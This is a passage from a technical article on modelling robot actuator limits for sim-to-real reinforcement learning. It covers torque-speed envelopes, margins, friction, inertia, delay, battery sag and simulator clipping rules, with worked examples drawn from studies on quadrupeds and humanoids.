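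Flips were unstable with the original policy and became stable once the team added the torque limits. Breakdancing stayed unstable until the team also widened the randomisation, which helped the robot tolerate small errors in the timing of contacts. Acrobatic moves needed both changes and a penalty on braking, because hard landings kept triggering the robot's electrical protection without the penalty. So torque limits seem to be enough for a short, violent push, while a landing or a hand on the floor introduces other errors.

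The grades are coarse (stable, unstable, failed), and the same step introduced both the limits and the correction network. Some of the improvement in flips could also have come from the additional training. With all the changes in place, the robot completed 53 of 55 flips.

A high jump also uses all the torque a robot has. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on one four-legged robot, a pre-programmed jump with the motors capped at 18 N m reached 1.075 m and a learned policy reached 1.01 m, or 94 per cent of that height. In simulation, using the motors' full 24.8 N m with stiffer control gains and looser filtering gave 1.42 m. A policy this close to the achievable height has almost no spare torque, so an error in the cap would almost directly change the height it learns to expect.

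A policy for a slow task can still fail on the robot if it was trained without a realistic actuator model. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) compares three policies for ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot, trained with the same rewards but different actuator modeling. The policy trained with only the robot's description file and no actuator model failed while walking forward at 1 m/s, and a crane had to catch the robot. The other two, each trained with a different realistic actuator model, walked successfully.

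Torque limits probably weren't the cause of that failure. Bjelonic and colleagues' model corrects armature, damping, friction, joint offsets and delay, and they fitted it without estimating a torque-speed envelope. ANYmal's fitted damping was around 5 N m per rad/s, so a joint turning at 4 rad/s loses about 20 N m to it, nearly a quarter of the 89 N m maximum. A simulator that omits this damping simulates even an easy walk incorrectly.

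### The case against more detailed simulators

In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), Benjamin Recht disputes the assumption that a more faithful simulator always leads to better control. He cites a self-driving study in which a crude model of the car, updated at a low rate, did as well as a more accurate one. His explanation is that a complicated system often looks simple when a controller can influence and observe only a little of it. In his view, nobody knows in general how accurate a simulator has to be, and engineers have to find out by trying.

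A controlled experiment on robot navigation supports him. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (*Rethinking Sim2Real*, 2022) trained policies to steer legged robots through buildings. Some policies learned in a simulator with full rigid-body physics, and others in one that moved the robot to its next position without simulating physics. On a real Spot robot, the policies trained without physics reached the goal in all 15 runs, while those trained with physics succeeded in 40 or 67 per cent of runs, depending on the simulator.

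Part of the advantage of training without physics was speed. In one comparison, the simulator without physics gave the policy about ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. But the policies trained with physics also did badly in a second physics simulator, which suggests that they had overfit to the details of the first.

The policies in that experiment chose a walking direction and a speed of up to 0.5 m/s once a second, and Boston Dynamics' own controller worked out the joint torques. A wrong torque limit in the simulator therefore could not directly affect the robot's motors. Truong and colleagues say that low-level walking controllers and dexterous hands do need high-fidelity simulation.

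Driving offers a useful parallel to torque limits, because the simple car model fails at a known point. The model assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) cites earlier work which found that the model's error becomes very large once sideways acceleration exceeds half of what friction allows. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1, that is about 4.9 m/s², which a car on a bend of 50 m radius reaches at 56 km/h. A more detailed tyre model adds little below that speed, but the simple model is misleading well above it.

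The robot results fit the same pattern. At 2 m/s, clipping the Hound's torques to the real envelope made no difference, so researchers who tested only that speed would have concluded that modelling motor limits was a waste of effort. At 5 m/s, the robot fell if the limits had been left out of training. Recht's scepticism is compatible with the sprinting results because whether torque limits matter depends on the task.

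Recht's harder objection is that a model must be "perfect in exactly the right places" and that engineers usually can't know those places in advance. ANYmal's failure at walking pace supports this, since many people would have expected success at such a low speed. The objection seems too pessimistic for torque limits, because an engineer can get a first torque envelope from the motor's datasheet and estimate what the task needs before training. Contact and friction are much harder to judge in advance.

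For those less predictable errors, field experience is probably the best guide. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a study of a robot boat that collects floating waste, recommends isolating the sources of error, ranking them by how strongly they affect the policy, and modeling the highest-ranked ones in more detail. For the boat, improving the actuator model helped more than improving the sensor noise model, but the paper warns against assuming the same ranking elsewhere.

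### Estimating the margin

The margin is the share of the available torque that the task leaves unused:

margin = 1 − (torque needed / torque available at that joint speed)

The relevant margin is the smallest one during the movement. If it is 40 per cent, the joint never needs more than 60 per cent of the torque the motor can produce at that moment, and if it is negative, the real joint can't do the movement as planned.

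A first estimate needs only a force, a speed and a length:

torque needed = force at the foot × lever arm

joint speed = speed of the foot relative to the body / lever arm

The lever arm is the distance from the joint to the line along which the foot pushes, and the foot's speed is measured along that same line. When a running robot pushes the ground backwards with a foot directly below the hip, the hip's lever arm is the length of the leg. When the robot jumps straight up with bent legs, the knee's lever arm is the horizontal distance from the knee to the foot, which shrinks as the leg straightens.

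A hypothetical robot has half-metre legs, with the invented joint from the earlier example (100 N m at stall, 20 rad/s unloaded, capped at 60 N m) at each hip and knee. Each foot pushes backwards with 40 N when the robot walks at 1 m/s, 80 N when it runs at 5 m/s and 90 N when it runs at 7 m/s. When it jumps, each foot pushes down with 200 N while the body rises at 2 m/s, and the knee's lever arm is 0.15 m.

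| Task | Joint speed | Torque needed | Margin, constant limits | Margin, real envelope | Margin, voltage 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, 1 m/s | 2 rad/s | 20 N m | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Run, 5 m/s | 10 rad/s | 40 N m | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Jump | 13.3 rad/s | 30 N m | 50% | 10% | −29% |
| Run, 7 m/s | 14 rad/s | 45 N m | 25% | −50% | −125% |

With constant torque limits, all four tasks look feasible, and the jump seems to use only half the motor's available torque. With the motor's real torque envelope, the jump has a margin of only 10 per cent, and it has none if the battery is slightly drained. The walk has the same margin in every column.

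The estimate should cover the worst conditions the robot is likely to face. A push from the side, a missed step or a heavy load can require far more torque than steady walking, and the battery may be low at the time.

None of the experiments above establishes how much margin is enough, so any threshold is a judgement. If more than about half the torque remains unused in the worst case, a constant limit at the motor's real cap is probably adequate, and the engineer's time is better spent on friction, armature and delay. With a smaller margin, the simulator needs a limit that falls as joint speed rises. The choice can differ from joint to joint. On Spot, Miller and colleagues gave the hips constant limits and the screw-driven knees limits that depend on angle and speed.

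If the rough estimate puts the margin near zero, the decision requires measured motor data and perhaps a refined model like BlackPanther2's, especially if the aim is the highest possible speed. If the estimated margin is clearly negative, no simulator setting will make the task feasible, and the robot needs an easier task or stronger motors.

Once a policy exists, simulation logs can replace the rough estimate. The engineer records torque and speed for each joint at every step and compares each pair with the envelope. Pairing a joint's highest torque with its highest speed would overstate the problem, because they often occur at different moments.

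Logged torques well within the limits are good evidence that the limits don't affect that policy under the conditions tested. Torques that exceed the limits are harder to interpret, because a policy trained without limits may use more torque than the task requires. Retraining with the real motor limits shows whether the task itself is too demanding. For example, the Hound ran at 6.5 m/s with a policy trained under motor limits, although a policy trained without them had exceeded those limits at that speed.

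The logs should also include the joints' total power, since they share a battery. In tests by Bjelonic and colleagues, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only about 3 m/s in reality, because the battery supplied at most 32 A. At 48 V, that is about 1,540 W for the whole robot. A joint at both its maximum torque of 89 N m and its maximum speed of 8.5 rad/s would deliver 757 W, so under constant limits, two of the twelve joints could use nearly all of that power.

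## Measuring what the real actuators can deliver

To estimate a task's margin, an engineer needs the real torque-speed envelope of each joint. The manufacturer's data sheet is usually the first source, but it tends to describe a motor alone on a bench with a steady power supply. In the robot, the same motor drives a gearbox with friction and seals, shares a battery with the other joints, and receives its commands after a delay. The table lists the quantities to establish, in the usual order.

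| Quantity | What it takes | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak and continuous torque | Data sheet, plus a heating test if the task has long efforts | The policy holds loads that overheat the motor |
| Torque-speed curve | A test stand, with the actuator off the robot | Too much simulated torque at high speed |
| Joint friction | A few minutes of motion without load | Small commands move the simulated joint but not the real one |
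| Rotor inertia | Data sheet and gear ratio, or a motion test | The simulated joint speeds up too quickly |
| Delay | Time-stamped commands and replies | Simulated corrections arrive too early |
| Battery voltage | Logs of the hardest planned movement | Full simulated torque when all the joints work at once, and shutdowns on the robot |

### From the data sheet to the joint

TYTAN, a 52 kg four-legged robot that Bjelonic and colleagues tested alongside ANYmal, is a simple example of converting motor limits to joint limits. Its hip motor reaches at most 25 N m and 94 rad/s. A 5.6:1 gearbox raises the maximum torque to 25 × 5.6 = 140 N m at the joint and lowers the maximum speed to 94 / 5.6 = 16.8 rad/s, before losses.

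TYTAN's knee is harder to characterize because a screw and lever drive it, so its gear ratio varies from 0.8 to 9 depending on the knee angle. The maximum torque therefore varies from 28 to 315 N m, and the maximum speed from 36 down to 3 rad/s. A single pair of torque and speed limits would be wrong at most knee angles.

The torque and speed figures on a data sheet may apply to the bare motor or to the gearbox output, and they hold only at one supply voltage. If the figures are for 48 V and the robot supplies 40 V, stall torque and no-load speed both drop by a sixth.

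Peak torque also needs a time limit. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Its shoulders and elbows work near their torque limits for several swings, so the team gave each of the 18 weaker actuators a simulated heat level I, from 0 (cold) to 1 (the limit):

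rate of change of I = ρ / (1 s) − I / (5 s)

Here ρ is the torque as a fraction of a 40 N m reference. Starting cold, a joint holding 40 N m reaches the limit in about 1.1 seconds, and one holding 20 N m in about 2.6 seconds. Below 8 N m it never reaches the limit, so the torque it can sustain is a fifth of the peak. The team estimated these constants from actuator failures on the real robot, which is expensive. Heating actually grows with the square of torque, so a model that is accurate at 40 N m is probably too strict at 20 N m.

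### Measuring the torque-speed curve

On a test stand, a brake or second motor holds the actuator's output at a chosen speed. The engineer raises the torque command until the measured torque stops rising, records the torque and speed, and repeats this at the next speed. According to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), most stands measure torque either with a sensor in the shaft or from the force on the restrained housing, and the second method is simpler and more robust. A stand can also measure efficiency, friction and the effective torque constant.

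The power supply also affects the measurements. For their single-actuator tests, Bjelonic and colleagues wired four car batteries in series to get a 48 V supply that would barely sag. This separates the motor's own limits from those of the robot's battery.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, measured the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1, a humanoid robot made by the company where they work. They set the simulator's limits at the "knee point" of each curve, meaning the corner where the flat torque cap gives way to the slope. (The name has nothing to do with the robot's knees.)

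| Booster T1 joint | Torque limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Waist | 25 N m | 12.57 rad/s |
| Hip pitch (leg forwards and back) | 45 N m | 16.76 rad/s |
| Hip roll and hip yaw | 25 N m | 12.57 rad/s |
| Knee | 60 N m | 12.57 rad/s |

These limits are constant, but a rectangle with its corner at the knee point fits inside the real envelope. For the invented joint used earlier, the knee-point rule gives limits of 60 N m and 8 rad/s. The simulated joint can then deliver at most 480 W, slightly less than the real motor's 500 W.

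The rule sacrifices some speed. The invented joint can produce 25 N m at 15 rad/s, but the rectangle excludes that point. This seems a good tradeoff for walking and moderate running, but a sprinting robot needs the part of the envelope that the rule excludes. The T1 walked and ran at up to 2.0 m/s on hardware. Chen and colleagues did not train a second policy with different limits, so we can't tell from their results how much the measured limits contributed and how much the rest of their method did.

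*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot bicycle whose simulated torque limits change from moment to moment with the maximum current, the supply voltage and the torque constant. The team measured the torque constants on its own test rig.

### Why motor current is a poor measure of torque

Multiplying the motor current, which the drive electronics already report, by the torque constant gives an estimate of torque without the work of building a stand and taking the robot apart. The estimate is least reliable at high torque and in joints with a lot of friction.

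The torque constant itself may be wrong. *Simple Torque-Observation Alignment for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Grasping with a Direct-Drive Gripper* (2026) models a current-based reading as the true torque multiplied by a scale error, plus a slowly drifting offset and noise. The scale error is the torque constant in use divided by the true one. If the data sheet's constant is 10 per cent too high, every torque reading is 10 per cent too high. The team corrected this by measuring the constant on a dynamometer, a stand that loads the motor and measures its torque.

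At high current, the torque constant stops being constant. The motor's iron can carry only so much magnetic flux, and as it approaches that limit (magnetic saturation) each extra amp adds less torque. For BlackPanther2, Tao and colleagues correct the commanded torque τ_c as follows:

output torque = τ_c × (1 − α |τ_c| / τ_max)

They fitted α to measured torque and current. If α were 0.15, for example, a command for the full 60 N m would produce only 51 N m, while a command for 10 N m would produce 9.75 N m. A check at low torque would therefore miss almost all of the error. *ZEST* (2026), a project on athletic robot skills, added a similar correction to its model of Spot for continuous backflips.

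Gears distort the reading further, and the direction of the distortion depends on which side is driving. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Compliant Bipedal Locomotion on Torque Sensor-Less Gear-Driven Humanoid* (Masuda and Takahashi, 2022) uses a gear model with one efficiency for when the motor drives the load and another for when the load drives the motor. Suppose both are 80 per cent, and the current implies 20 N m at the joint. When the motor drives the load, the joint delivers 16 N m. When the load drives the motor, as when a leg absorbs a landing, the joint resists with 25 N m. For any load in between, the joint stays still, so the same current is consistent with any torque from 16 to 25 N m.

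ANYmal's joints combine several of these problems. Each joint has a spring in series with a harmonic drive, a compact, high-ratio gear with a flexible toothed ring. The joints' damping is about 5 N m per rad/s, compared with 0.2 to 1.7 for TYTAN's hips, and it absorbs torque without changing the current. The spring also has to wind up before torque reaches the leg, so the joint torque lags behind the current.

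Some of the motor's torque accelerates the rotor and gears instead of reaching the leg. In TYTAN's hip, this takes about 3 N m when the joint accelerates at 200 rad/s².

A torque sensor at the joint avoids most of these errors. Miller and colleagues say the torque feedback in Spot's motor controllers spared them some of the usual modelling of gears and unreliable actuators. If a robot lacks such sensors and its task comes close to the actuators' limits, at least one actuator of each type should be tested on a stand.

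### The friction that standard randomisation left out

Friction is easier to measure, and leaving it out of the simulation can stop a robot from walking. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot made by Lenovo. They first trained it with conventional domain randomisation, which varied the joints' inertia, damping, motor strength and controller gains. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.

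The randomisation had left out static friction, the torque needed to get a joint moving. Varying the damping does not compensate, because damping torque is proportional to speed and is zero when the joint is still. To measure the friction, the team moved an unloaded lower-leg joint back and forth in a sine wave and fitted inertia, damping and static friction to the recorded motion. They did the same with a Unitree Go1, a popular four-legged robot.

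| Lower-leg joint | Go1 | Saturn Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0.0121 kg m² | 0.0145 kg m² |
| Damping | 0.034 N m per rad/s | 0.070 N m per rad/s |
| Static friction | 0.048 N m | 0.442 N m |
| Static friction as a share of maximum torque | 0.13% | 0.98% |

Saturn Lite's joints had about nine times the static friction of the Go1's. The main cause was the sealing rings used for waterproofing. Removing them cut the friction by 70 per cent. The robot needed the seals, so the team put them back and changed the training instead.

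With the measured friction added to the simulator, the robot stood still throughout training, probably because the small random movements of an untrained policy could not overcome the friction. Training succeeded when the friction varied across simulated robots from zero to 1.2 times the measured value, so that some were easy to move. The resulting policy walked steadily on flat ground and climbed stairs. A policy trained with a neural-network actuator model, fitted to data from the robot's backward walking, walked only on flat ground.

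Friction equal to 1 per cent of the maximum torque has a surprisingly large effect, possibly because a walking policy makes many small corrections. With a stiffness of 50 N m per radian, a joint at rest has to be half a degree from its target before the controller produces 0.44 N m, so smaller corrections don't move it. That doesn't explain why only forward walking failed. Hu and colleagues also describe what the robot could and couldn't do, without giving trial counts, but the difference between falling and climbing stairs is large.

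The policy trained without static friction performed best of the three in Webots, a second simulator, so a test there could not have revealed the problem.

### Rotor inertia and delay

With a gear ratio of N, the rotor's inertia as felt at the joint (the armature) is

armature = N² × rotor inertia

The rotor must accelerate N times as fast as the joint, which gives one factor of N, and the gearbox multiplies the torque this takes by N, which gives the other. Chen and colleagues used this formula for every joint of the T1.

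For TYTAN's hip, the figures that Bjelonic and colleagues give imply a rotor inertia of about 0.000364 kg m². With the ratio of 5.6,

armature = 5.6² × 0.000364 = 31.4 × 0.000364 = 0.0114 kg m²

Forgetting to square the ratio would give 0.0020, less than a fifth of the right value. Units can also cause errors, because motor data sheets often give inertia in g cm². One g cm² is a ten-millionth of a kg m², so this rotor's inertia would be listed as 3,640 g cm².

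The gear on the motor's shaft adds 0.0051 kg m² to the rotor's inertia, bringing the total to 0.0165 kg m², of which the rotor accounts for about 70 per cent. Bjelonic and colleagues moved the actuator with the drive's friction and torque-ripple compensation switched off, then fitted its inertia to the recorded motion. The result agreed with the calculated total to within 2 per cent. Switching the compensation on made the actuator behave as if it had a further 0.0081 kg m² of inertia, so the drive should run in the same mode during the measurement and on the finished robot.

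Miller and colleagues measured delay by repeatedly timing how long Spot took to confirm that it had applied a command. They then delayed commands in simulation by 5 ms. Bjelonic and colleagues inferred a delay of 7.5 ms for both ANYmal and TYTAN from the robots' motion. In 7.5 ms, a joint turning at 10 rad/s moves 0.075 radians, or about 4 degrees. With TYTAN's stiffness of 60 N m per radian, that changes the torque by 4.5 N m.

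### Battery voltage under load

A battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a large current and recovers when they stop. Ongan and colleagues included this sag in their monkey-bar simulator. They added up the magnitudes of all the joint torques and multiplied the sum by 0.0375 V per N m to get the drop from a nominal 51 V. The simulated voltage moved towards the new value with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. They tuned the model until it reproduced voltage logs from real jumps.

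On the real robot, the joints' combined mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kW during the jump up to the bar. The voltage fell as low as 34.7 V, which is 68 per cent of the nominal value. At 10 rad/s, the invented joint can produce 50 N m at full voltage but only 18 N m at 68 per cent.

Without the sag model, the jump drew so much current that the robot browned out, meaning the voltage fell too low for its electronics. The team then trained with the model and a reward penalty for voltages below 40 V. The robot did not brown out in any of the 15 hardware trials and completed the whole sequence in 14. Because the team added the model and the penalty at the same time, either might account for most of the improvement.

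The formula is a rough approximation because the current a battery supplies depends on mechanical power and heat. A stationary joint holding a load uses much less power than one producing the same torque while moving fast, so a constant tuned to jumps may be wrong for other movements. To allow for this, Ongan and colleagues varied the constant between 0.5 and 1.5 times its fitted value during training.

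Voltage also falls slowly as the battery empties. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) models this decline separately from the brief dips and estimates both from motor commands and rotor speeds, without a current sensor. For a legged robot, the simplest precaution is to repeat the hardest movement on a nearly empty battery.

It also matters where the voltage is measured, because a reading at the battery misses the drop along the wiring to the motors. *Rhoban Football Club* (2019), from the winners of a robot football league for small humanoids, reports that the voltage differed by up to 4 V between the first and last of the six motors wired along one leg. On a three-cell battery, that left about 8 V at the ankle.

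### Fitting the numbers from the whole robot's motion

An engineer can record the assembled robot moving and search for simulator parameters that reproduce the recording, instead of testing parts one by one. Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely, then send every joint a chirp, a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily. The method needs only about 20 seconds of joint angles and no torque sensors.

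The search then replays the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters, and keeps adjusting the parameters to reduce the difference between simulated and real joint angles. A robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters: inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

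The legs must hang free because the body's inertia would otherwise mask the motors' inertia. The chirp should ideally go up to half the policy's rate, or 25 Hz for a policy that acts 50 times a second. ANYmal's suspended set-up could only reach 2 Hz, which is about twice the frequency of its walking motion and the minimum Bjelonic and colleagues recommend.

Fitted parameters can reproduce the motion without being physically correct. For one of TYTAN's hips, the whole-robot fit gave an armature of 0.106 kg m², about four times the value expected from the actuator and its compensation. Part of the excess was thigh inertia that the search had assigned to the armature because the design files understated it. The files gave the thigh's inertia as 0.023 kg m², but the team measured 0.079 kg m² by letting the thigh swing as a pendulum.

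*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) reports a similar problem in a leg driven through a linkage. Correcting the simulated linkage's dynamics cut the average joint position error by 81 per cent, with the actuator parameters and 3 ms delay kept the same in every version.

Swinging the legs in the air also gives little information about torque limits, because the motors never work hard. Bjelonic and colleagues list voltage and current limits as future work. Their method could accurately model how ANYmal's joints respond to ordinary commands and still let the simulated robot sprint with more torque than the real motors can produce.

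Miller and colleagues went after the limits directly, using data from a running robot. They put a first policy on Spot and recorded four command sequences, including a run at 4 m/s, five times each. Small errors in foot contact soon make a simulated run diverge from a real one, so they compared the overall distributions of joint angles, speeds and policy outputs instead of matching the runs moment by moment. A search over 1,000 sets of eight parameters gave these values for forward and reverse motion:

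| Fitted parameter | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque | 97.0 N m | 108.8 N m |
| Maximum speed | 25.0 rad/s | 22.2 rad/s |
| Speed at which torque starts to fall | 9.5 rad/s | 8.3 rad/s |

The remaining two parameters were hip friction (0.008 N m) and knee friction (0.180 N m). If the torque falls linearly, the fitted forward envelope allows at most about 980 W, while constant limits at the same maximum torque and speed would allow over 2,400 W. After retraining with the fitted values, Spot ran at 5.2 m/s, up from 3.8 m/s with the first policy.

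This approach needs a policy that can already run on the robot, and it constrains the envelope only in the regions that policy has visited. Both the old and the new policy also had trouble swinging the legs fast enough, which Miller and colleagues attribute to power distribution limits they had not modelled. Tao and colleagues cite the Spot work as an example of modelling battery voltage, but the torque-speed limits in that work don't depend on voltage.

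A policy's failed attempts on the robot are still useful data. Masuda and Takahashi fitted their small humanoid's parameters to a simple squatting motion, trained a policy and tried it on the robot. When it failed, they searched again for parameters that reproduced both the squat and the spread of rewards from the failed attempts. Policies trained with the revised parameters could balance under strong disturbances and walk on uneven ground.

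## Setting actuator limits in the simulator

Measured limits affect training only if the simulator applies them to every torque. Engineers can choose from several rules for this, and the more exact ones need more data about the motor.

| Limit | Data it needs | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Constant torque and speed | Two numbers per joint | Too much torque at high speed |
| Torque that falls linearly with speed | Stall torque, no-load speed and torque cap | Somewhat too much torque near top speed |
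| Cap on total power | The power that the battery or drive electronics allow | No account of the heat from holding a load still |
| Curved boundary | Resistance, inductance, magnet strength, number of magnetic poles and supply voltage | Voltage sag and heating, unless modelled separately |

The power cap supplements the other limits, because it restricts the joints' combined effort and not any one joint.

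### Constant limits

The simplest rule cuts off any torque beyond a fixed value:

applied torque = clip(commanded torque, −τ_max, τ_max)

Here clip(x, a, b) is x if x lies between a and b, and otherwise the nearer of a and b. Isaac Lab's ideal PD actuator works this way, with τ_max equal to the motor's maximum torque times the gear ratio.

Adding a constant speed limit doesn't make up for the missing slope. In Isaac Lab, the speed limit doesn't reduce the torque as the joint approaches it. The physics engine brakes the joint only once it exceeds the limit. The hypothetical joint from earlier (100 N m at stall, 20 rad/s unloaded, capped at 60 N m) would therefore keep its full 60 N m almost up to 20 rad/s.

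The surplus can be large on a powerful robot. In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8 m humanoid that ran 100 m in 14 seconds. Its leg joints have a peak torque of 330 N m and a no-load speed of 19.15 rad/s. A simulator that allowed both at once would let a single joint deliver 6,320 W. If the torque instead fell in a straight line from 330 N m at standstill to zero at the no-load speed, the joint could deliver at most about 1,580 W, though a higher stall torque would raise that figure.

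Huang and colleagues used Isaac Lab's built-in joint drives and had to penalise energy use to keep the joints' power within the motors' capacity. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hips and knees were at about 99 per cent of their torque limits. Relaxing those limits in simulation made the robot faster, so setting them too high for a robot like this produces simulated speeds that the hardware can't match.

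### Torque that falls with speed

Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, trained a 60 kg four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw a ball, lift dumbbells and pull a sled. At joint speed ω, their simulator kept each torque between these two bounds:

upper bound = τ_max × (1 − clip(ω/ω_max, 0, 1))

lower bound = −τ_max × (1 + clip(ω/ω_max, −1, 0))

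Suppose τ_max is 60 N m, ω_max is 20 rad/s and the joint turns at +15 rad/s. The upper bound is 60 × (1 − 0.75) = 15 N m. The lower bound stays at −60 N m because its clip returns zero when the speed is positive. A negative torque at a positive speed is braking, so the rule cuts the limit on driving torque to a quarter and leaves the limit on braking torque unchanged. When the joint turns the other way, the lower bound limits driving torque and the upper bound limits braking torque.

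The asymmetry is realistic, because back-EMF helps a motor to brake. Shin and colleagues found that when the KAIST Hound runs at 6.5 m/s, its knee motor brakes early in each stance and its torque follows the braking side of the boundary, where more torque is available than in driving. A rule that cut braking and driving torque equally would have removed some of this extra braking torque.

Fey and colleagues' rule has no flat section, because the limit starts to fall as soon as the joint moves. With τ_max at 60 N m, it gives the invented joint 15 N m at 15 rad/s, when the real joint has 25 N m. Setting τ_max to the stall torque of 100 N m corrects that point but allows far too much torque at low speed. Using both numbers solves the problem:

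upper bound = min(60, 100 × (1 − ω/20))

This is the clipping rule in Google DeepMind's motor model, written for a joint at full voltage. The table compares the rules for the invented joint at 15 rad/s.

| Rule | Driving torque | Braking torque |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limit | 60 N m | 60 N m |
| Fey and colleagues, τ_max = 60 N m | 15 N m | 60 N m |
| Slope with a separate cap | 25 N m | 60 N m |
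| Same slope and cap, braking also reduced | 25 N m | 25 N m |

### The limits and friction of the Unitree G1

The last row of that table follows the approach of *OmniXtreme*, the acrobatics project with the Unitree G1 humanoid. Wang and colleagues give each motor one peak torque for driving and a higher one for braking. The simulator chooses between them by checking whether the commanded torque and the speed have the same sign. Either way, the limit is flat up to a speed ω₁ and falls to zero at ω₂:

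limit = peak × (1 − (|ω| − ω₁) / (ω₂ − ω₁)) for speeds between ω₁ and ω₂

| Motor | Main joints | Driving peak | Braking peak | ω₁ | ω₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7520-22.5 | Knee, hip pitch and roll | 111 N m | 131 N m | 14.5 rad/s | 22.7 rad/s |
| 7520-14.3 | Hip yaw, waist yaw | 71 N m | 83.3 N m | 22.6 rad/s | 35.5 rad/s |
| 5020-16 | Ankle, shoulder, elbow | 24.8 N m | 31.9 N m | 30.9 rad/s | 40.1 rad/s |
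| 4010-25 | Wrist pitch and yaw | 4.8 N m | 8.6 N m | 15.3 rad/s | 24.8 rad/s |

After clipping, the simulator subtracts friction:

applied torque = clipped torque − (μ_s × tanh(ω/0.01) + μ_d × ω)

The first term is dry friction, which is nearly constant once the joint moves. The tanh function replaces the sudden jump at zero speed with a steep but smooth rise. The second term grows with speed. For the knee, μ_s is 2.4 N m and μ_d is 0.24 N m per rad/s. At 20 rad/s, the knee motor's limit is 36.5 N m and friction takes 7.2 N m, so 29.3 N m reaches the leg.

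The smooth version of friction is zero when the joint is still, so it can't hold the joint in place as true static friction would. A torque of 1 N m should leave this knee stuck, but in the simulator the knee creeps at about 0.004 rad/s, which hardly matters. The steepness of the curve is a bigger risk. Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg m² moves at 0.01 rad/s, and the simulator applies the friction for a full 5 ms step. The friction changes the speed by about 0.09 rad/s, so the joint reverses and may then jitter around zero. A shorter time step or a gentler curve reduces this risk.

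Reducing the braking torque to zero at ω₂ is stricter than back-EMF requires. If a landing spins the simulated knee faster than 22.7 rad/s, only friction slows it, although a real motor could probably still brake. The stricter rule may approximate the limits of the battery and drive electronics, which must absorb the energy that braking returns.

Even so, the rule lets a knee brake at 131 N m and 14.5 rad/s, which is 1,900 W. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a knee's braking power exceeds 150 W:

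penalty = 10 × ((braking power − 150 W) / 500 W)²

The penalty rises from 0.9 at 300 W to 10 at 650 W, which is twice the maximum total reward for following the motion.

With the penalty, the policy succeeded on the real robot in 143 of 157 trials across all skills. Most of the remaining failures were hard landings that triggered protection against excess current, excess power or low battery voltage. The same motions worked reliably in simulation, including a second simulator. Torque-speed limits for each motor can't prevent such failures when the cause is the joints' combined demand on the power supply.

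### A cap on total power

For the arm of their robot, Fey and colleagues clip the torques a second time so that

|τ₁||ω₁| + |τ₂||ω₂| + … ≤ P_max

where the sum runs over all the arm's joints. The manufacturer built a protective state into the arm that cuts in when it draws too much power, and the team found in its experiments that the cap helped to keep the arm out of it.

The simulator can enforce the cap by multiplying every torque by P_max divided by the total absolute power whenever that total exceeds P_max. Suppose one joint drives with 40 N m at 5 rad/s, a second drives with 20 N m at 8 rad/s, and a third brakes with 10 N m at 4 rad/s. The total is 200 + 160 + 40 = 400 W. With a cap of 300 W, the factor is 0.75, and the torques become 30, 15 and 7.5 N m.

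Because the total uses absolute values, a braking joint adds to it even though the joint may be returning energy. This is cautious if the other joints can use that energy, and about right if the electronics turn it into heat. Scaling every torque also reduces braking torque, so an engineer may prefer to scale only the driving joints, particularly on legs that have to absorb a landing.

The sum measures mechanical power, so a joint that holds a heavy load without moving contributes nothing, even if its motor gets hot. Covering that case requires a model of heating or battery current. For a legged robot, P_max can be set from the battery's current limit, such as the 32 A limit that slowed ANYmal, minus an allowance for heat in the motors.

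### The curved boundary of a brushless motor

The straight line comes from the equation for a simple DC motor. Most robot joints use brushless motors, in which electronics switch the current among three windings. According to Google DeepMind's description of its motor model, the simple equations apply equally to brushless motors. Tao and colleagues show where this stops being true for BlackPanther2, their sprinting robot.

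Engineers describe the currents in a brushless motor with two components that rotate with the rotor. The q-axis component produces torque, and the d-axis component lines up with the rotor's magnets. BlackPanther2's controller keeps the d-axis current at zero, so a simplified model assumes that the d-axis voltage is zero too. But a turning motor with current i on the q-axis needs voltage on both:

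v_d = −N ω L i

v_q = R i + N ω ψ

τ = 1.5 N ψ i

N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, L the inductance of the windings on the q-axis, R their resistance and ψ the magnetic flux from the rotor's magnets. All speeds and torques here are the motor's, before the gearbox. The supply limits the two voltages together:

v_d² + v_q² ≤ (0.95 × V_bus / √3)²

V_bus is the supply voltage, and the factor of 0.95 is a safety margin. Substituting the first three equations into the fourth gives a quadratic in ω, whose solution is the highest speed at which the motor can produce a torque τ:

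ω_c = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

a = 4L²τ² / (9ψ²) + N²ψ²

b = 4Rτ / 3

c = 4R²τ² / (9N²ψ²) − (0.95 × V_bus)² / 3

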